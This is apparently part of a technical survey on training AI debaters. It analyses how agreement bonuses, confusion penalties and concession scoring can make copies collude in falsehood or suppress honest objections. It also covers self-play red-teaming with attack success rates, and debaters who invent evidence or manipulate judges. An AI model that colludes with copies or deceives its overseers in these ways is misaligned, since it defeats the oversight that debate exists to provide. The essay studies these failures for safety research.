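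*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* proves that total regret stays bounded under this tie rule. Under any other tie rule, it grows no faster than √T. For example, if the learners stay with their current line in a tie, their runs last 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 and so on rounds, and each learner's average regret after 10,000 rounds is about 0.008 instead of 0.0001. Fictitious play has no such guarantee against an arbitrary opponent, so these results depend on the learner facing its own copy.

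In other games, even the averages may keep moving. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages in fictitious play approach the set of equilibria in every zero-sum game. But *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) shows that in some games with many equilibria, the averages never settle on a single one, no matter how the players break ties.

### What sampled debaters still share

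Language models usually sample their text at random, so two copies have the same probabilities but may write different speeches. How often they match depends on how predictable the policy is. If a copy chooses each of the three lines equally often, two independent samples match a third of the time, as they would for unrelated debaters. If it chooses one line 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, the copies match in 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 66% of debates.

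Both copies also see the same question. Suppose the network tends to use statistics for questions about economics and precedent for questions about law. Over all questions it might use each line equally often, while the copies still match 66% of the time. Low regret rules out this habit, because a fixed policy can also depend on the question. A debater that always chose the line that beats the opponent's usual one for that type of question would gain 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per debate. Matching that comes from changes in the weights over training is harder to remove, because no single fixed policy can follow those changes.

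Shared blind spots are a more serious problem for debate. Suppose two models each miss 10% of the flaws that matter. If their gaps are unrelated, both will miss the same flaw only 1% of the time, but if they are exact copies, both could miss the same 10%. Random sampling helps only if the model sometimes produces the missing objection. If it never does, retraining one copy against the other may miss the problem, just as it may miss exploration hacking.

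### Normalizing rewards by role

One seat may have an advantage. If the first speaker wins 70% of debates, and a win earns 1 and a loss −1, the first speaker's average reward is 0.4 and the second's is −0.4. When a training method compares the reward for every speech with the overall average of zero, it tends to reinforce the first speaker's speeches and discourage the second's, regardless of quality. These effects cancel over many samples, but they add noise to each update.

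Liu and colleagues reduce this noise by subtracting a running average of the rewards for each game and role. The average includes a small share of the current game's reward, so subtracting it shrinks the expected update by a fixed factor without changing its direction. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within 200 training steps, and its score on general reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With the correction, the score rose from 40% to 47%.

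In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) also subtract a separate average for each role. They trained models on tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and the cooperative card game Hanabi. Removing the separate averages hurt the poker model most clearly. Its score in a harder poker game fell from 64 to 36 when it moved first and from 62 to 22 when it moved second. The Hanabi model, whose two roles earn similar rewards, lost only about two points on a harder version of the game. The results for tic-tac-toe were less consistent, and removing the averages improved some scores.

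Neither method divides by each role's standard deviation, but many versions of GRPO divide by some standard deviation, which multiplies rewards by a positive factor. In pure debate, one debater's reward is the negative of the other's, so both roles have the same standard deviation and the game remains zero-sum. Shaping terms can give the two roles different factors, but if the collapse theorem applied to the original rewards, it still applies after rescaling by fixed factors.

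There are three exceptions to this reassurance:

- **The factor covers only part of the reward.** If verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.25, dividing them by it makes them four times as important relative to a length penalty that the developer adds afterwards.
- **The factors change during training.** If both debaters have the same factor in each round, low regret on the scaled rewards makes a weighted average of their play close to minimax. If their factors change differently, the verdict terms no longer cancel in the proof.
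- **The seats compete for the network's capacity.** When an update helps one role but harms the other, the factors determine which matters more.

GRPO also scales reward differences by a different factor for each question. If a debater wins seven of eight attempts, the standard deviation is about 0.33, compared with 0.5 if it wins four. Each reward difference on the question with seven wins therefore counts about 1.5 times as much. This scaling wouldn't change the best responses of a network that could learn every question separately, but a real network has to make trade-offs between questions.

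### Experiments with competitive and cooperative rewards

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024), an early experiment, compared several objectives within one negotiation game. It used GPT-3.5, which later models have surpassed. Two copies of the model discussed how to divide books, hats and balls, which each player valued differently, then privately submitted their claims. If the claims did not add up to the full set, both scored zero.

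If the players' items were worth X and Y, the first player received X + λY and the second Y + λX. With λ = 0, each player's reward depended only on its own items. With λ = 1, both received the total, and with λ = −1, the game was zero-sum. In each of up to ten iterations, the copies played 500 games, and Liao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on dialogues with above-average scores.

| Objective | Score against a copy, before and after | Score with humans, before and after |
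|---|---|---|
| Own items (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Total for both (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |

Most of this improvement came from following the rules and reaching valid agreements. With λ = 0, agreement between copies rose from 6.8% to 96.4% of games. Under the cooperative objective, 89.6% of games between copies eventually ended in an outcome that could not be improved for one player without hurting the other, compared with only 38.0% of games with humans. Training on this objective can thus teach copies to find a joint gain, but some of that skill may depend on playing with a copy.

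In the zero-sum version, the copies agreed more often with each other, but the model did not improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests it failed to reach agreement with humans in about 95% of games. It had learned to submit the items its opponent should receive instead of its own claim. When both copies did this, their submissions still added up to the full set, but the convention failed with anyone who followed the instructions.

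Liao and colleagues attribute this habit to the small number of successful games available for training. Their selection rule may also have contributed. Because few games had positive scores, they added games where both players scored zero but reached a valid agreement. This gave both copies a reason to agree beyond the zero-sum reward. The experiment therefore shows how copies can develop a private convention, but it is poor evidence that zero-sum rewards alone would produce one.

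Later experiments had more success with competitive games. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a negotiation game. Its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. During training, it won between 50% and 52% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. Two similar versions normally win about half their games against each other, so these win rates do not measure how strong either one is.

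Yuan and colleagues trained another 4-billion-parameter model on both competitive and cooperative games. Training raised the model's average accuracy on math and science questions from 72.5% to 76.0% when several copies debated, and from 79.1% to 82.2% when they worked in a cooperative system. Models trained only on tic-tac-toe or poker did better in debate than the one trained only on Hanabi, a cooperative game, but the poker model matched the Hanabi model in the cooperative system. An invalid move carried a penalty of 10 during training, more than twice the largest game reward, so even the competitive games were not exactly zero-sum.

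These studies show that models can learn useful skills by playing against themselves. They measured game scores and accuracy, but not how exploitable the models were or whether their opponents shared their mistakes.

### Copies or separate models

The main argument for copies is that neither debater has an advantage in skill. Suppose defending the truth raises a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, but its opponent's greater skill lowers that chance by 15 percentage points. The truthful debater then wins only 45% of debates, and the honesty margin is −0.05. Between equally skilled copies, the margin would be 0.1. Copies also have the same beliefs, so if one knows that its claim is false, the other probably knows too. A liar is then less likely to win by knowing something its opponent doesn't.

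Sharing weights also saves memory, and each debater's opponent improves along with it. Training against a fixed opponent has worked less well. Yuan and colleagues found that a model trained against a fixed poker expert played that game well but scored zero in every other game they tested. Liu and colleagues' model, trained against a fixed Gemini model, went from winning none of its games against Gemini to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. These comparisons do not show that sharing weights is better than training two separate models that both keep learning.

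Separate models are more useful for finding blind spots, but only if their knowledge differs. Two debaters fine-tuned from the same base model may still miss the same flaws. Separate weights also do not remove a shared incentive. The learners that Anagnostides and colleagues studied shared no weights and had no communication channel, yet they found a joint gain when the rewards allowed one.

For most debate training, copies are therefore the better default, provided that each side is trained on its own reward. A developer can then test them against a model with different pretraining and check whether it raises decisive objections that neither copy ever made. This is more useful evidence than a high win rate, which could just reflect that model's greater skill.

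## Rewards for agreement, clarity, format and other side goals

Developers may also want debaters to agree with each other, argue clearly, follow a format or admit mistakes. Rewards for these goals preserve the collapse if their total across debaters is a sum of terms that each depend on only one debater's behavior, but few of these rewards meet that condition.

| Side reward | What determines it | Is the total separable? |
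|---|---|---|
| Correct format in simultaneous speeches | Each debater's own speech | Yes |
| Correct format in a reply | The reply and the statement before it | No, but a debater can always earn it |
| Bonus for matching answers | Both answers | No |
| Penalty when the judge is confused | Both debaters' arguments | No |
| Extra loss for a refuted argument | The argument and the objection to it | No |
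| A debater's own stake in the final answer | Both debaters' arguments | No |

### Agreement

Two models that reach the same answer may seem more trustworthy than two that disagree, so a developer might reward agreement. In the answer game, a true answer earns the honesty margin m against a false one. Suppose each debater also gets a bonus b when their answers match. Each cell gives the first debater's reward, then the second's.

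| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| True | b, b | m, −m |
| False | −m, m | b, b |

If both debaters answer falsely, each gets b, and a debater that switches to the truth gets m instead. Joint falsehood is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when b is at least m. Joint truth is always an equilibrium, but each debater's reward is also b, so the bonus gives them no reason to prefer it.

When the bonus b is smaller than m, a debater earns at least m − b more for a true answer than for a false one, whatever the opponent does. A debater with average regret ε therefore answers falsely at most ε/(m − b) of the time. With m = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a bonus of 0.05 raises this limit from 10% to 20%.

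When b is larger than m, the outcome depends on where training starts. A debater does better by lying if its opponent tells the truth less than (b − m)/(2b) of the time. With m = 0.1 and b = 0.2, this threshold is 25%. Two copies of a model with a common misconception from its training data could easily start below it, and each would then reinforce the other's mistake. If the second debater sees the first one's answer before choosing, it copies that answer whether it is true or false. The first debater gets b either way, so it has no reason to be truthful.

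Economists have studied similar rewards under the name peer prediction, which pays people based on how their reports compare when nobody can check the information. The simplest version pays two people whenever their reports match. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) notes that they can collect the maximum payment by always submitting the same report.

A more careful version, the correlated agreement mechanism, pays 1 if two reports on the same question match and subtracts 1 if a report matches the other person's report on the previous question. Two people who always say yes now get nothing. But if they alternate together, saying yes to one question and no to the next, their reports match on every question and never across consecutive questions, so each earns 1 per question without looking at any of them. Against a partner who alternates, any fixed habit, including honesty,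 averages about zero. Each person's average regret is therefore about −1, and the negative sum of their regrets again shows that they have a common interest.

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, prove that every mechanism that compares a fixed number of recent reports has this weakness. Under any such mechanism, some learners with vanishing regret never settle on the truth. They also prove a positive result for correlated agreement. If two agents choose among strategies only by how much each strategy has earned so far, and favor the leading one strongly enough, they end up either both telling the truth or both reporting its opposite. This result covers only yes-or-no questions and four strategies per agent, so it offers little assurance about language models, but it shows that the learning algorithm can matter when low regret alone is not enough.

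### Cooperative debate

Some researchers would replace competition between debaters with cooperation. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of prompting two language models to find errors in another model's answers. The prompts told the models to compete to convince a judge, seek a consensus, or collaborate by adding missing evidence and accepting each other's correct points.

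On four of six pairs of models, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone, on a measure that gives extra weight to catching errors. Competing debaters invented evidence and overstated their confidence. In consensus-seeking debates, strong models gave up correct judgments to agree with weaker ones. Only collaboration beat the better single model on average.

Chen and colleagues did not train the debaters, so these results show how models respond to instructions, not what they would learn from the corresponding rewards. Their theoretical ranking also favors collaboration by construction, because it compares the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibrium of collaborative debate. In that worst case, a liar can send any message that an honest debater can, so the judge cannot tell them apart. This corresponds to an honesty margin of zero,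 where the collapse theorem does not guarantee honesty either.

The collaborative debaters are supposed to maximize the information their messages carry about the correct answer. A developer cannot compute this reward without already knowing the answer. The reward also does not distinguish truth from consistent falsehood, since a debater that always states the opposite of the truth conveys just as much information to a judge who knows it does this.

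### Penalties for confusing the judge

A developer might penalize both debaters when a debate leaves the judge confused. The researcher Vojtěch Kovařík argued in 2020 that this would discourage useful criticism, in a passage that Abram Demski quotes in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Kovařík imagines a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

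Suppose the debater starts with a 50% chance, and pointing out the flaw raises this to 55% if the judge is not confused. Counting a draw as half a win, the debater's expected score depends on what happens after a confused debate:

| If the judge is confused | Stay silent | Point out the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The debate is a draw | 50% | 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 50% = 54.5% |
| Both debaters lose | 50% | 0.9 × 55% = 49.5% |

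With the joint penalty, this objection is worth making only if the chance of confusion is below 9.1%. For an objection that raised the chance of winning to 70%, the limit would be 28.6%. The penalty therefore suppresses subtle objections first, although a judge is least likely to find those without help.

Scoring both debaters zero when the judge is confused also gives them a shared reason not to object. Suppose each has noticed a flaw in the other's case, and pointing it out shifts the odds 5 percentage points in their favor but has a separate 10% chance of confusing the judge. If neither objects, each scores 50%. If only one objects, the objector scores 0.9 × 55% = 49.5% and the other scores 0.9 × 45% = 40.5%. If both object, each scores 0.81 × 50% = 40.5%. So a debater never gains by objecting, and both do best when neither does. If confusion leads to a draw instead, objecting adds 4.5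 points whatever the opponent does, so both object and the judge hears about both flaws.

Making the rule constant-sum would remove the debaters' common interest but might not remove the deterrent to honest criticism. If a debater who confuses the judge loses and its opponent wins, the critic in Kovařík's example still expects 49.5%. If confusing debates count as draws, a debater with only a 20% chance of winning can raise its expected score to 50% by making the debate incomprehensible, while the joint penalty would leave it with nothing. Draws are therefore better than the joint penalty when honest criticism is the main source of confusion, but worse when losing debaters confuse the judge on purpose.

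A separable penalty changes debaters' total reward without giving low-regret debaters any way to profit from coordination. Kovařík's further suggestion, that any departure from fully adversarial rewards will probably make debaters weigh their opponent's flaws against their total reward, is therefore too broad.

### Rewards for conceding

Demski reached the opposite conclusion from Kovařík and proposed a debate that is not zero-sum. The judge scores each statement as it is made. A player gets 1 point for a statement that appears to defeat the previous one, and the other player loses 2. A player who concedes gets 0. Scores accumulate, and the debate may end at random after any turn.

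The proposal assumes that every bad argument has a convincing refutation. A dishonest objection earns a point, but an honest opponent will refute it if the debate continues. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending before the refutation. If the refuted player lost only 1 point, which would make the scoring zero-sum, the dishonest objection would be worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average, slightly better than conceding. With a loss of 2 points, it is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so conceding is better.

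The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the larger loss also discourages honest objections. If the player who lied can answer an honest objection with another convincing lie, the honest player may prefer to concede. The table gives the expected score for an objection and the reply to it, ignoring later turns.

| Objection | Chance that a reply would refute it | Refuted player loses 1 | Refuted player loses 2 |
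|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest, against a true argument | 100% | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Honest, with a judge who is hard to fool | 20% | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Honest, with a judge who is easy to fool | 60% | 0.46 | −0.08 |

Demski accepted this point and agreed that the chance of a successful dishonest reply would have to stay below about half in every case, a demanding condition. Each refutation also lowers the players' total score by 1, so they share an interest in having few refutations. The easiest way to have few is to stop objecting, as in the concession game.

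Shah also argued that ordinary zero-sum debate does not need the larger loss. If honest arguments eventually reach a point that nobody can convincingly dispute, the honest player gets the last word and wins. If every argument has a convincing rebuttal, the players' options look the same whether they are honest or not, so no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski later added a note conceding that the post gives little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring, but still thought that honest rebuttals might be easier to find than dishonest ones during training, even if both always exist.

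Part of Demski's case still holds after this exchange. If both players can be honest, a developer with a reliable lie detector could penalize every lie without making the game unplayable for one side. However, zero-sum debaters can also both be honest, by giving the same true answer. Demski also noted that honest players concede as soon as they can, so training provides little practice at refuting lies.

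### Format rewards in a red-teaming game

The clearest recent attempt to reconcile side rewards with zero-sum theory comes from red-teaming, in which an attacker looks for prompts that make a model misbehave. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, the defender responds, and a separate classifier judges the result.

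The reward has four parts:

- The defender gains if its response is harmless and loses if it is harmful. The attacker gets the opposite.
- The defender gains for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and loses for the reverse. The attacker again gets the opposite.
- Each player gains for separating its private reasoning from its public answer in the required format, and loses otherwise.
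- The attacker gains if its rewritten prompt keeps the original intent, harmful or harmless, and loses otherwise.

The method made models considerably safer. One set of disguised harmful prompts succeeded 74.2% of the time against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before training and 37.2% after. The rate was 50.5% for a model that had the same additional fine-tuning but was trained only as a defender against fixed attacks. The self-play model answered 96.9% of harmless prompts written to look harmful, down from 99.2% before training. Training against a changing defender also produced more varied attacks. No tactic exceeded 30% of attacks under self-play, while an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks.

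Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium of the pure zero-sum game responds safely to every prompt. The proof doesn't cover the format and intent rewards, so they treat these rewards in an appendix as constraints on which policies each player may use. The game is zero-sum within those constraints, and a large enough penalty for breaking them should produce nearly the same equilibrium.

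This argument works for the attacker, who moves first. Its format and the intent of its prompt depend only on its own policy. The defender's format also depends on the prompt. Suppose one defender policy breaks the format when a prompt contains unusual symbols, and another never does. If the format reward is r for success and −r for failure, the total shaping is:

| | Defender sometimes breaks format | Defender always keeps format |
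|---|---|---|
| Attacker sends plain prompts | 2r | 2r |
| Attacker sends unusual symbols | 0 | 2r |

The crossed difference is 2r, so the total is not separable. A larger r increases this difference and trains the defender to keep the format only on prompts it encounters. But the defender can always avoid the penalty, so the limited guarantee for soft length penalties still applies.

The safety proof has two gaps. It compares the defender with one that refuses everything, but under the appendix's rules the defender can't refuse harmless requests. It also considers an attacker who always sends the same bad prompt, even though the attacker must produce harmless ones too. Both gaps can be fixed by treating harmful and harmless requests separately, provided at least one permitted policy responds safely to every prompt.

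Another red-teaming study suggests a better reason to expect a stable outcome. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, reject zero-sum rewards because an attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They instead reward the attacker for making the defender treat harmful requests as harmless and harmless requests as harmful. Neither player then benefits from gibberish. (*Be Your Own Red Teamer* takes the other side: *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) keeps the two rewards opposed so that both cannot improve together.)

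The game of Paulus and colleagues still has only one Nash equilibrium. Each player has a KL penalty, so the attacker gives some probability to every prompt that the reference model might produce. The defender moves last, so it has one best way to respond to each prompt, whatever the attacker's overall policy. The attacker therefore faces a fixed opponent and also has one best policy.

The same reasoning rules out other CCEs. A defender that commits to its best response does at least as well on every prompt as it would under any coordinated plan. Self-RedTeam also has one move per player and a KL penalty, so the argument applies to it if we treat the two roles as separate players with full control over their responses. The argument does not extend to debates with three or more turns. A debater that speaks twice can commit to a better final reply only by also committing to a fixed opening,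 which may mean giving up a coordinated plan that benefits it.

### Debaters with a stake in the answer

So far the shaping terms have come from the developer. The debaters may also care which answer the judge accepts, and this gives them a common interest even if the training rewards sum to zero.

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models agents that know the correct answer to a question and a human who does not. The agents announce answers in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. If they all agree, the human accepts their answer and picks one of them at random as the winner. Otherwise they present evidence, and the human picks an answer and then a winner from its supporters. An agent gets 1 for winning, plus a small amount e if the human's answer is correct. If e is negative, the agents prefer the human to be wrong.

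Sornwanee proves that a small e can determine whether every agent tells the truth. If true answers are slightly easier to support and e is slightly negative, all agents tell the truth when their number is even and lie when it is odd. The pattern reverses if false answers are easier to support and e is slightly positive.

In a debate between two agents, however, a small e makes no difference. Suppose the true answer wins whenever the agents disagree:

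1. If the first agent tells the truth, the second gets 1/2 + e by agreeing and only e by lying, so it agrees.
2. If the first agent lies, the second gets 1/2 by agreeing and 1 + e by telling the truth. It tells the truth unless e is below −1/2.
3. The first agent therefore expects 1/2 + e from the truth and e from a lie, so it tells the truth.

If false answers win instead, the same steps lead both agents to lie, even if they slightly prefer the human to be right, so the outcome depends on which answers are easier to defend. A third agent changes this because it can break a tie between the first two. It has the same chance of being picked whichever side it joins, so even a tiny preference about the final answer decides its vote, and the earlier agents anticipate this.

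The two-agent result is reassuring partly because it assumes that the truth always wins a contested debate (a margin of 0.5). With a smaller margin m, an agent that contradicts a lie wins with probability 1/2 + m and has e added to its reward when it wins. It prefers to go along with the lie if (1/2 + m)(1 + e) is less than 1/2. This happens when e is below about −0.17 at m = 0.1, and below about −0.04 at m = 0.02. A weak common preference can therefore keep both agents lying on questions where the truth has only a slight advantage.

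### Training the judge

Debaters can learn to exploit a fixed judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an experiment in which training against a weaker judge improved accuracy on math problems but also taught debaters to manipulate the judge. An obvious response is to train the judge too, which Kenton and colleagues did not do but research on related games has. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) trains a verifier alongside the model whose answers it checks. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) generalizes this approach, on the hypothesis that it will scale best if the verifier can learn the protocol.

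A judge with its own reward is a third player, and the collapse theorem does not cover three-player games in general. Cai, Candogan and colleagues identify an exception in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*. In a polymatrix game, each player chooses one strategy, uses it in every two-player game it plays, and receives the sum of its payoffs from those games. If all the players' payoffs always add to zero, the marginals of every CCE form a Nash equilibrium.

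The two-player proof carries over because a player that commits to a fixed strategy plays a separate contest against each opponent, so correlation among the opponents does not matter. If the players in an n-player ε-CCE instead randomize independently according to their marginals, no player can gain more than nε by deviating.

Even this exception gives weaker protection than a two-player game. Cai and colleagues describe a three-player example in which one player gets −1 in one equilibrium and 0 in another. A different player has a strategy that guarantees it the best worst-case payoff, but no equilibrium uses that strategy. Debaters who take turns meet the extra condition that Kalogiannis and Panageas set for games with several states, but their payoffs would still have to be pairwise.

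Rewarding the judge for accuracy usually breaks both conditions. The debaters' verdict payoffs sum to zero, but the judge's accuracy varies, so the total varies too. The verdict also depends on all three players at once. In the checking game, debater A argues honestly or lies, and debater B checks or passes. If the judge follows the argument, A's payoffs have a crossed difference of 1 + 1 − 0 + 1 = 3. If the judge ignores the argument and tosses a coin, A's expected payoffs are all zero, and so is their crossed difference. The crossed difference would be the same with either judge if A's payoff were a sum of pairwise contests.

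A developer can recover the two-player result by training in phases. While the debaters train, the judge stays fixed and the debaters' game is constant-sum. The developer then freezes the debaters and trains the judge on questions with known answers. The collapse theorem applies to each phase of debater training, but it does not guarantee that the phases will converge or that the judge will improve on questions whose answers nobody knows.
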